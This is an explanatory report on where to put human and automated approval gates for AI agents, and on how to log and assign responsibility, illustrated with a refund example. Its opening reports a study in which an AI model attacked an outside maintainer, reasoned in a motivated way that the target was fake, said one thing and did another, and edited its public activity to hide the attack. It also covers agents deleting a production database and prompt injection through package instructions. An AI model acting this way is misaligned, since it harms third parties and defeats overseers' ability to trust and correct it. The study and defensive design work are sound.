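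With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behavior didn't change. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only when the researchers added a section that explicitly ordered it not to attack did the number fall, to 3 of 25. (The researchers counted a run as continuing if the model completed a harmful action, attempted one or prepared for one.)

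Correcting the false belief at step 2 didn't change the result, so that belief doesn't meet the definition of a decisive error, at least at the point where the researchers corrected it. The order changed the result in 22 of 25 runs, which makes the lack of a clear prohibition at step 0 a better candidate for the decisive error than the agent's mistake about who the maintainer was.

However, the edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the experiment tested only whether the facts could make the agent drop a plan it already had. A replay from before step 2 would better test whether the agent would have formed the plan if it had known those facts from the beginning.

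By the time the replays began, Mythos 5 had settled on the attack firmly enough that new facts changed its answers but not its actions. Its reasons also seemed to come after the choice. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn, and the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though little it had encountered supported this. In 18 of these runs, another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favored a link in one run and pointed neither way in the other six.

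Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though plenty of human programmers have such a file. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, though they had no access to information about the training.

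The results fit best with Mythos 5 making its choice well before step 3 and then defending it. They don't show that it chose before doing any reasoning. Nobody read its internal state, and it may have reached the plan through a long stretch of written reasoning before the replays began. The choice also wasn't final, since a direct order usually reversed it.

They also give another reason to distrust the confessions. Given the same summary, Mythos 5 would answer that an attack would harm a real person if asked about it, but would attack if told to get on with the task. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to what governed its actions. Most other models in the study showed the same gap between answers and actions to some extent, though for several it shrank or disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

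To find out how common the behavior is, the team also built 100 simulated exercises, each with a tempting outside target that the agent had no permission to attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
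| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is a reason not to treat the two zeros as equal. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further if the attack were easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tools' results were fabricated.

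Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't separate the two. It is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognized during the original run that its targets were real.

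### Where each incident went wrong

All three agents had more power than they needed, so all three incidents can be counted as support for the grant view. The support is strongest where somebody could easily have granted less. Yue could have done so, as could AISI, which already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It would have been harder for Crane, because no available token was limited to changing domains.

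PocketOS is still the clearest example of a failure at the step where access is granted, because in Crane's account no person or rule could refuse the agent access to the database once it had the token. Better judgment by the agent would have helped, but so would almost any restriction on the token or the file that contained it.

In the incident with Yue's inbox, the approval step failed. Yue had thought about the risk, chosen the right safeguard and tested it on a smaller inbox. But only the model's own text enforced the safeguard, so it wasn't a gate. AISI's replays suggest that keeping the instruction in the summary would probably have helped but might not have been enough, though the replays used a different model on a very different task.

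In AISI's test, only a maintainer outside the pipeline stopped the malicious code. The maintainer didn't work for AISI, didn't know a test was taking place, and had to resist a deliberate attempt at deception. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Another Mythos 5 incident suggests what can happen without such a person. Red Sky Alliance reports that in a separate evaluation, the model published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the code ran on 15 real systems within an hour. Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI without a maintainer's approval, so nobody could refuse it.

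## Which steps should have a gate

If a company could have only one gate, the commit point would be the best place for it, because every route to the effect passes through that point. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and sent its deletion request to Railway. A gate on the agent's usual tools might never have applied to that request, but a gate at Railway would have.

Earlier gates can help because the commit point often lacks information. The shop's payment service receives an order number, an amount and perhaps a record of the approval, but not Reed's message, so it can't compare the two names. If the shop attached the message to every request, a single late gate could catch Reid's refund, but it would still be too late to stop anything that took effect earlier in the run.

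### Five gates for one refund

| Gate | Information available | Errors it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the grant | The agent's job, tools and limits, but nothing about any customer | Refunds above the limit | Staff handle the larger refunds |
| On the plan | The complaint and the intended steps, but no order yet | A refund where the customer wanted a replacement | A pause before work starts |
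| On the handoff | The complaint and the subagent's answer | The wrong customer's order | False alarms, for example when a customer ordered under another name |
| On the tool call | The exact order and amount, plus whatever the shop adds to the screen | An amount or reason that doesn't fit the complaint | A person's time, or a classifier's errors |
| On the posting | The current state of the order and the approval | Second refunds and withdrawn approvals | Work to connect the systems, and refusals when a record has changed |

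A gate on the grant takes little effort because a person decides once, but that decision can go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a customer support agent much like the shop's. An organization gives an outside scheduling component broad access when the system starts up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would make this attack much harder.

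AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, resource or kind of input. Riskier operations, including financial transactions, should either get no standing approval or have it reconfirmed regularly. The shop would be ignoring this advice if it dropped its reviewer and relied on the $500 limit from weeks ago.

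A gate on the plan helps when the task is unclear. IMDA suggests prompting the agent to summarize its understanding and ask for clarification before it proceeds. This gate would not have caught the error in Reed's case, because the complaint was clear and the wrong order appeared after the plan.

The handoff is the first point where a gate could have caught the mistake. The cyber agencies recommend controls on handoffs between agents, and IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text. The subagent could return the customer's name, email address, order number and amount in separate fields, and ordinary code could compare the name and address with Reed's message. If they didn't match, the orchestrator could search again without involving anyone. The comparison takes almost no compute, so the shop should run it again before the money moves, in case the orchestrator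 has since copied the wrong order number.

A person reviewing a tool call can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, if the screen shows enough information. One of AWS's built-in approval features gives the shop's software only the function's name and inputs. AWS lists showing reviewers only the proposed action as a common mistake, so the shop would have to add the complaint to the screen.

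An approval at this point can also take a long time. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a system that pauses an agent's code before a chosen tool runs. After the approval, the system runs the code again, reusing the recorded results of earlier calls, and then makes the approved call. If the agent looked up an order on Monday and somebody approves the refund on Thursday, the refund relies on Monday's lookup. The gate on the posting is meant to catch anything that changed in between.

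### Two reviewers and 1,000 refunds

Suppose the shop adds a second reviewer at the tool call. It handles 1,000 refunds, 10 of them bad, and its reviewers catch bad refunds at the same rates as the testers and auto mode caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

| Who reviews | Dangerous commands stopped in the study | Bad refunds that go out |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 143 of 1,053 | 8.6 of 10 |
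| The classifier alone | 937 of 1,053 | 1.1 of 10 |
| Both, and either can refuse | 943 of 1,053 | 1.0 of 10 |
| Both, but the person can overrule a refusal | 137 of 1,053 | 8.7 of 10 |

It's tempting to work out the third row by multiplying. The person misses 86.4% of bad refunds and the classifier misses 11.0%, so together they should miss:

> 0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095, or 0.95 of 10 bad refunds

The true figure is 1.04. This small difference is most of what the person was supposed to add. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of them. The multiplication predicts about 16, which overstates their contribution by a factor of more than two and a half.

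Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates works only if their misses are unrelated. Here they were related, since testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier to recognize were probably hard for people too.

At these rates, adding a human reviewer alongside the classifier stops about one more bad refund per 17,500 requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people typically took 23 seconds to judge a request when the screen included its exact inputs. At that speed, the shop would pay for about 112 hours of reviewing to stop one more $420 mistake.

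The last row assumes that people judge a flagged refund no more carefully than any other. A warning would presumably make them look harder, so 8.7 is pessimistic. Still, how the shop combines its reviewers matters far more than whether it has one or two. Anthropic now has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

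These rates may not hold for refunds, where a person could easily be the better reviewer, because a bad refund looks much more ordinary than the commands in the study. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that named a single target, it missed 94.4% of the unsafe actions. At that rate, 9.4 of the 10 bad refunds would go out. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 43% of unsafe requests on the screen with exact inputs, which would let 4.3 through. However, half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one bad refund in a hundred might be less alert.

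A second reviewer adds more when it has different information from the first. For example, a rule that compares the names would catch Reid's refund even if both orders had cost $40. In that case, a tired person and the classifier would both have little evidence of a mistake.

### Delay, staging and undo

Gates also work better if effects happen later, because more can come to light before the commit point.

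The simplest method is delay, such as Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions. Cloudflare's approval requests can stay open for months or longer without keeping an agent running. Its sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after 4 hours, alerts a manager after 24 and stops waiting after 7 days. But waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the shop held Reid's refund for a day and told nobody, it would make the same mistake a day later. If it wrote to Reed at once about a $420 refund for a coffee machine, Reed would probably reply that there was no coffee machine. (The message would also reveal what somebody else had bought, so the shop should leave out the product.)

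Staging means preparing an effect somewhere harmless and releasing it in a separate step. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished code changes for review. The agents' edits commit Adobe to very little until somebody accepts them. The shop could have its agent add refunds to a list that a clerk releases each afternoon. Two refunds for the same order are easier to spot on a list than when they arrive hours apart. But a clerk with 200 refunds to release at once may not read them all.

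Undo postpones the moment when harm becomes permanent, though it doesn't strictly move the commit point, since the effect has already happened. Dayos relies on undo for the 60% of IT requests its agent handles without an engineer. Those actions are all reversible, so a reviewer audits only a selection of them biweekly. Undo is less useful to the shop, which would probably need Reid's cooperation to get the $420 back.

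Some effects are hard to handle with these methods. The shop can hold an email in an outbox, but it can't count on withdrawing the email after it arrives. A company can delay signing a contract, but once it has signed, it usually needs the other side's consent or a right to cancel to get out of it.

Disclosure is the hardest case, because it can't be reversed and it often happens during a step that looks like reading. For example, an agent that searches the web for a customer's name and address sends them to the search company. The gate must therefore cover every way data can leave. Auto mode now checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination, because the same upload can be routine or a leak.

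Willison describes an attack that might get past any such check. The instructions in a software package tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them also sends out all the data it can find. Willison responds by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which puts the gate at the step where access is granted.

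### How the Agent Payments Protocol splits up a purchase

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases made by agents. AP2 gives each company involved in a purchase its own check. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported it at launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2 originally used three signed records, called mandates. An intent mandate recorded what the buyer wanted, a cart mandate the final basket, and a payment mandate the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Either can be open, stating limits, or closed, covering one exact purchase. The open mandates replace the intent mandate.

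In an example from the payment company Worldline, somebody wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers as soon as they go on sale, for less than €250. With the buyer absent at the time of sale, version 0.2 works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The buyer reviews them on a trusted screen, which mustn't use a language model, and approves them for signing. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
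2. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout, with its contents and price.
3. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key.
4. The credential provider, the company that supplies the buyer's payment details, checks the payment mandates against the buyer's limits and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates against the cart and the limits, then starts the payment.
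6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the checkout.

The open mandates bind the agent to the buyer's limits. The merchant's signature commits the merchant to supplying those items at that price, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Only the agent signs the closed mandates, so they commit the buyer only through the open mandates.

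The checks don't cover requirements the buyer leaves out. If the open mandate doesn't mention a size, the agent can buy €240 sneakers that don't fit and every check will pass. A merchant that finds the request too vague can bring the buyer back to approve the exact cart. This extra gate is useful, but the merchant may skip it because it also wants to make the sale.

Another weak point is double spending. Under the specification, an agent must not present a second open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

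AP2 isn't yet part of ordinary card payments. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes plans to standardize it alongside Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for proving what a buyer authorized. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (October 2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks still don't routinely exchange information about what a buyer authorized, and that the card standards body EMVCo is developing its own framework for doing so. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

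AP2 is for purchases, so it wouldn't cover the shop's refund, but the shop could copy the idea. Its order system could sign a statement naming the customer the order belongs to, and the payment service could refuse any refund where that name differs from the one on the complaint.

### What the official guidance recommends

IMDA, AWS, the cyber agencies and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency all want people involved in irreversible or high-risk actions. They differ on how much an agent should do. The cyber agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the shop's refunds. However, the same document also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. IMDA and AWS accept agents that make payments, as long as somebody approves the payments.

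The cyber agencies also want the most gates. They recommend monitoring the agent while it works, with a way to interrupt it, and requiring approval at decision steps. Afterwards, they recommend audits and a way to reverse the agent's actions. IMDA limits approvals to a few kinds of checkpoint. AWS sorts actions by risk and lets agents read freely, but its baseline requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes. For a coding agent, that could mean a prompt for every edited file, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's warning that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping.

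The cyber agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person when the stakes are high. The tester study gives reason to expect less protection from using several agents than it seems to offer. If a person and a classifier tend to miss the same commands, the misses of several agents running on one model probably overlap even more.

Sources also differ on what to show the reviewer. AWS wants the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. For a refund, seeing the complaint and the order side by side would help the reviewer more than anything the orchestrator wrote about them.

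AWS takes the strictest position on classifying actions. It says fixed rules should ultimately determine an action's risk level, because hostile text in the material an agent reads could cause a model to label a dangerous request harmless. Auto mode uses a model to judge risk, but that model doesn't receive the tools' outputs, which removes much of the text AWS is worried about.

### Whether more gates make people careless

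The main objection to adding gates is that people answer each one less carefully. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as they answered more prompts. If one reviewer at the shop worked through all 1,000 refunds in a row at the lower rate, 9.5 of the 10 bad ones would go out. People may also turn the gates off. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely, until the company adopted auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) also points out that waiting for a person holds up the work when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

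This is a good argument against asking people more questions, but it doesn't apply to gates that run without a person. In the shop, code can check the handoff and the posting, the administrator sets the grant once, and plans for simple refunds rarely need review. Only the gate on the tool call requires someone to review every refund, and the shop could limit it to large or unusual ones.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers did much worse than the classifier. That makes sense if such changes are rare, since a person who gets one serious prompt a week will probably read it more carefully than a tester reads the fiftieth. The recommendation makes less sense if users lose the classifier when they switch to manual review.

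Automatic gates can bring the problem back if they prompt the reviewer every time they block a step. When the names don't match, the shop's software should send the orchestrator back to search again or ask Reed for the order number. If it asks the reviewer whether to go ahead anyway, a tired reviewer will probably say yes.

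## What a log must contain to show where a choice was made

If a tired reviewer approves a wrong refund, the shop can only trace how it happened from what its software recorded. One approach is to record only actions, such as which tool the agent called, who approved the call and what the payment service did. This takes little storage, keeps customers' messages out of the log and is enough to balance the accounts. The other approach also records what each step received, because the same refund can be right for one order and wrong for another.

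In the TraceElephant results, a model found the step responsible for a mistake less often without the inputs, which is a reason to keep them in the log. IMDA counts logging among an agent's core components and wants it to cover actions, decisions and interactions, which is more than a list of tool calls.

### What each view needs

| If this decided the outcome | The log needs |
|---|---|
| The effect becoming permanent | The exact effect, its time, the approval or standing permission that covered it, and the facts the service checked at that moment |
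| The approval | Who answered, what the screen showed, how long it was open, and the answer |
| An earlier step | Every step's full input and output, and enough of the surrounding state to rerun it |
| A choice inside the model | The exact model version and settings, the full input, and any written reasoning |
| The grant of powers | The permission settings in force during the run, who chose them and when, and which credentials the agent could reach |

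A log of actions covers most of the first row and little of the others. For the approval, the log must include what the approver saw on screen. In one of the OpenClaw cases, the screen left out some of a command's arguments, so someone reading a log of the full command could wrongly conclude that the approver had seen them. The length of time a prompt was open is weaker evidence that the reviewer considered it, because the reviewer may have been away from the screen.

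The log doesn't need to store the model's internal state, since anyone with the same model and the same text can recompute it. The shop probably couldn't do this with a hosted model, and neither could anyone else once the provider had deleted that version.

The log should include a copy of the permission settings from the time of the run, because the shop may have changed its $500 limit since then. The copy should also show which limits software enforces and which exist only as text in a prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 84% to 96% of the security rules in instruction files had no control enforcing them.

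### A record of the refund

A fuller record of steps 2 to 5 might look like this, with invented numbers and times:

```
STEP 2  Orchestrator chooses          request R-881
  started by  step 1 result, 10:02:31
  input       complaint from Dana Reed: "$40 order arrived broken"
              subagent's answer: order 7731, Dana Reid,
              coffee machine, $420
  model       name, version, settings
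  reasoning   "The item arrived broken, so a refund is due."
  output      refund order 7731, $420

STEP 3  Reviewer approves             request R-881
  approval    A-417, covers refund of order 7731, $420
  reviewer    staff member 12
  screen      "Order 7731. $420. Arrived broken."
  open        10:02:40 to 10:02:44
  answer      yes

STEP 4  Agent calls refund tool       request R-881
  call        C-902, refund order 7731, $420
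  approval    A-417
  permission  refunds up to $500, settings version 3,
              chosen by administrator 2

STEP 5  Payment service posts refund  request R-881
  effect      $420 to the card used for order 7731
  for call    C-902
  checks      A-417 still valid; no earlier refund
  posted      10:02:46
```

A log of actions would contain only the output, answer, call and effect lines. The shop could also learn from the full record that the orchestrator had both names and both amounts in its input, and that the reviewer answered within four seconds.

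People could still disagree about which step decided the outcome, but they would be arguing from the same facts. The shop would need an equally full record of step 1 to find out why the subagent returned Reid's order.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation's start and end times and usually links to the operation that began it. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for calls to models and tools. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an agent's name, ID and version, the conversation it belongs to, and model settings such as the random seed, which would help someone rerun a step.

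By default, the conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs, which are often large and sensitive, as well as the arguments and results of tool calls. A company has to opt in to record them. With the default settings, the record of step 4 would show that the agent called the refund tool, and when, but not the order number or the amount, so it would be incomplete even as a log of actions.

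For live systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. In April 2026, the document still listed a shared format for those references as a to-do.

Authorization is a bigger gap. The AI company TinyFish points out in *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* that the conventions have no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it, or which approval belongs to which action. TinyFish attributes this to the conventions suiting developers looking for bugs, while auditors have different questions. The shop could add its own fields, as in the sample record, but other companies' software couldn't interpret them.

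The conventions could still gain such fields. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21.

### Tracing where information came from

Spans mainly record which operation started which, while a provenance model records where each piece of data came from. The usual standard is PROV, from the web standards body W3C. PROV has three main categories: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible).

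*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents' tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. In the shop, the resulting graph would link the refund to the tool call, the tool call to the model call that requested it, and the model call to a prompt containing the subagent's answer. An engineer could start from the $420 and follow the links back to the search, or start from the search and find everything that used its result.

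The team developed this for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent there chooses how to print each layer partly based on its earlier choices, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the object. The researchers showed that people can query the graph to find where an error came from, but they didn't measure how often the answer is right. Their first version also records only an agent's ID and name, although the model can also store the agent's configuration.

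According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, PROV can't directly express that one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another. For Reid's refund, the graph would show that the orchestrator had both the complaint and the order, but not that a $40 order can't be for a $420 coffee machine. A person or another program would have to compare the contents.

The links don't show influence either, because everything in a prompt counts as an input to the model's answer, even if it didn't affect that answer. Testing for influence still requires a rerun.

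### Connecting a subagent's work to the request

Every step in the sample record has the same request number. The harness has to attach that number when the orchestrator hands work to a subagent, and each tool and outside service has to keep it. Otherwise, the log would not link the search in step 1 to the request. Each step's entry also needs the ID of the step that started it, because two subagents may work on the same request at once.

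Honeycomb, a monitoring company, recommends that the calling agent record the handoff and that the subagent record its work under its own name. The handoff record should include the exact instruction. In the shop, the instruction would show whether the orchestrator gave the subagent Reed's email address or only a name easily confused with Reid's.

These links are separate from the delegation tokens that record whom an agent is acting for, and an investigator needs both. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, an investigator could follow the links from the finance subagent's payment back to a user who had only asked for a summary.

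The connection can also break within a single agent, when the harness replaces a long text with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording which identifiers and fixed constraints each summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. Such a record would have shown whether OpenClaw's summary dropped Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

### Stopping an agent from changing its own log

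An agent with access to its log could hide what it did. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The most important protection is to have other software write the log to storage that the agent has no credentials for. If PocketOS had kept its logs in the same Railway account as its database, the agent could have reached them too with the token it found.

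A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system that runs on a separate machine from the agent and gives each row of its log a hash. In simplified notation:

> hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard way of computing hashes, n is the row's number, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous row's hash. If somebody changes the reviewer's four seconds to forty, the row no longer matches its hash. Correcting that hash breaks the link to the next row, so every later hash in the log has to be recomputed too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a program that recomputes such a chain from the first record and reports the first mismatch.

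Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, and cutting off the last few rows leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. The system in *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

Even then, the chain only protects what is in the log. It can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that every action has a record. The shop could catch refunds missing from its log by comparing it with the payment service's own list.

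### Storage, secrets and privacy

Hash-chained action logs need little time and storage, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, according to figures cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At that size, the logs for 1,000 refunds with seven steps each would take less than 4 megabytes.

Full inputs take much more space because the harness sends the model the whole growing text at each step. If an agent adds 1,000 words at each of 100 steps, copying every input in full would store about 5 million words. Keeping the inputs is practical if the log stores each piece once and records by hash which pieces each step received, which would take 100,000 words plus the references.

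A more serious problem is that logs can expose secrets. PocketOS's agent read a file containing an access token, so a log of its full inputs would also have contained the token, perhaps where another agent could find it. OpenTelemetry lets a company's own code alter content before the log stores it, and that is a good time to remove passwords and card numbers.

Removing too much from a log can destroy the evidence. If the shop replaced every customer's name with "[name]", the log would no longer show the difference between Reed and Reid. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "customer 118" and "customer 204", would preserve the mismatch without showing the names to everyone who reads the log.

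Customers' data also shouldn't stay in a log forever. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and erases it after a set period, but keeps the rows and records the erasure. The hash chain still passes its check because the hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted content. After the erasure, the shop has only a log of actions, so it should choose a period long enough for customers to complain and for staff to investigate.

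The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not give the true cause of a choice. The log should label it as text the model wrote and keep it separate from what other software recorded. The log should record explanations that people ask for afterwards, such as the confession Crane published, as later messages, not as the reason for the action.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Logging will be a legal duty for some agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

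artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives two start dates. The duty begins on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, before an amendment postponed them. Providers and the companies that use their systems must then keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

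Article 12 specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For these systems, the law requires more than a record of actions. The logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Whether Article 12 applies therefore depends on what an agent is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies a customer service agent that processes refunds as high-risk only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. The shop's agent would fall outside Article 12, although EU data protection law would still apply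 to its logs. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk.

A vendor can't rely on a disclaimer to avoid the duty. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Splitting the work among subagents doesn't avoid the duty either. The compliance company Enzai points out that the guidelines treat agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The draft is not binding.

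It is less clear whether an ordinary system log would be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that it wouldn't be for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because such logs don't show how people delegated tasks and exercised oversight. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't mention approvals for most systems. But the Act separately requires companies to assign people to oversee high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists the evidence of oversight they should have, including a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and what triggers an intervention. A company that needs this evidence anyway has good reason to record the approval in the same log as the action.

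Two draft technical standards on logging, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually settle some of the details. In April, the standards bodies were aiming to finish them by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. To trace drift, a company would need to know which model version, instructions and permissions were in use when the behavior changed.

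## Who is responsible for the outcome

Suppose the shop's log is complete and everyone agrees that the search at step 1 decided that Reid would get the refund. The shop still has to work out who is responsible, because a subagent can't repay $420. One approach follows the trace to the people nearest the deciding step, such as the engineers who built the search. The other assigns responsibility by role, so the shop answers for its refunds whatever the trace shows.

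European data protection law combines the two by placing duties on the company that carried out whichever step was really the decision.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

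That argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against SCHUFA's position. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and that the score itself significantly affected OQ because lenders relied on it so heavily that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score was therefore an automated decision, even though the lender formally decided later.

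The Court also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would have made no decision. The lender generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the details, so OQ would have had nobody to ask. The Court therefore identified the decision-maker partly by considering who could answer for the decision, whereas the usual order is to find out who decided and then hold them responsible.

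This resembles the view that an earlier step decided the outcome, but the Court relied on how lenders usually treat low scores, not on whether a different score would have changed OQ's result. The shop could apply the same test to its reruns. The orchestrator went ahead with the wrong order in 30 of 50 reruns, while the automated reviewer approved every wrong refund it received. The reviewer relied on the orchestrator much more heavily than the orchestrator relied on the subagent, so the decision would be at step 2.

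Article 22 almost certainly wouldn't cover the refund, since looking up an order doesn't evaluate anyone and $420 on Reid's card is hardly a serious effect. Article 22 would be more relevant if the agent closed the accounts of customers it suspected of fraud.

According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent OQ's case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law allows this kind of scoring.

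### Later cases

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied the ruling to the case of a consumer who had submitted an online application to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part.

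According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the authority found that both companies had made automated decisions. The supplier's decision was allowed because it was necessary for entering into a contract, though the authority reprimanded the supplier for not explaining it. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, so no exception applied. The authority banned KSV1870 from scoring the consumer for automated decisions without consent.

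So one rejection involved two legal decisions, and each company was responsible for its own. Dividing responsibility this way makes it hard to identify a single deciding step, but it is probably fairer than holding either company responsible for the whole process.

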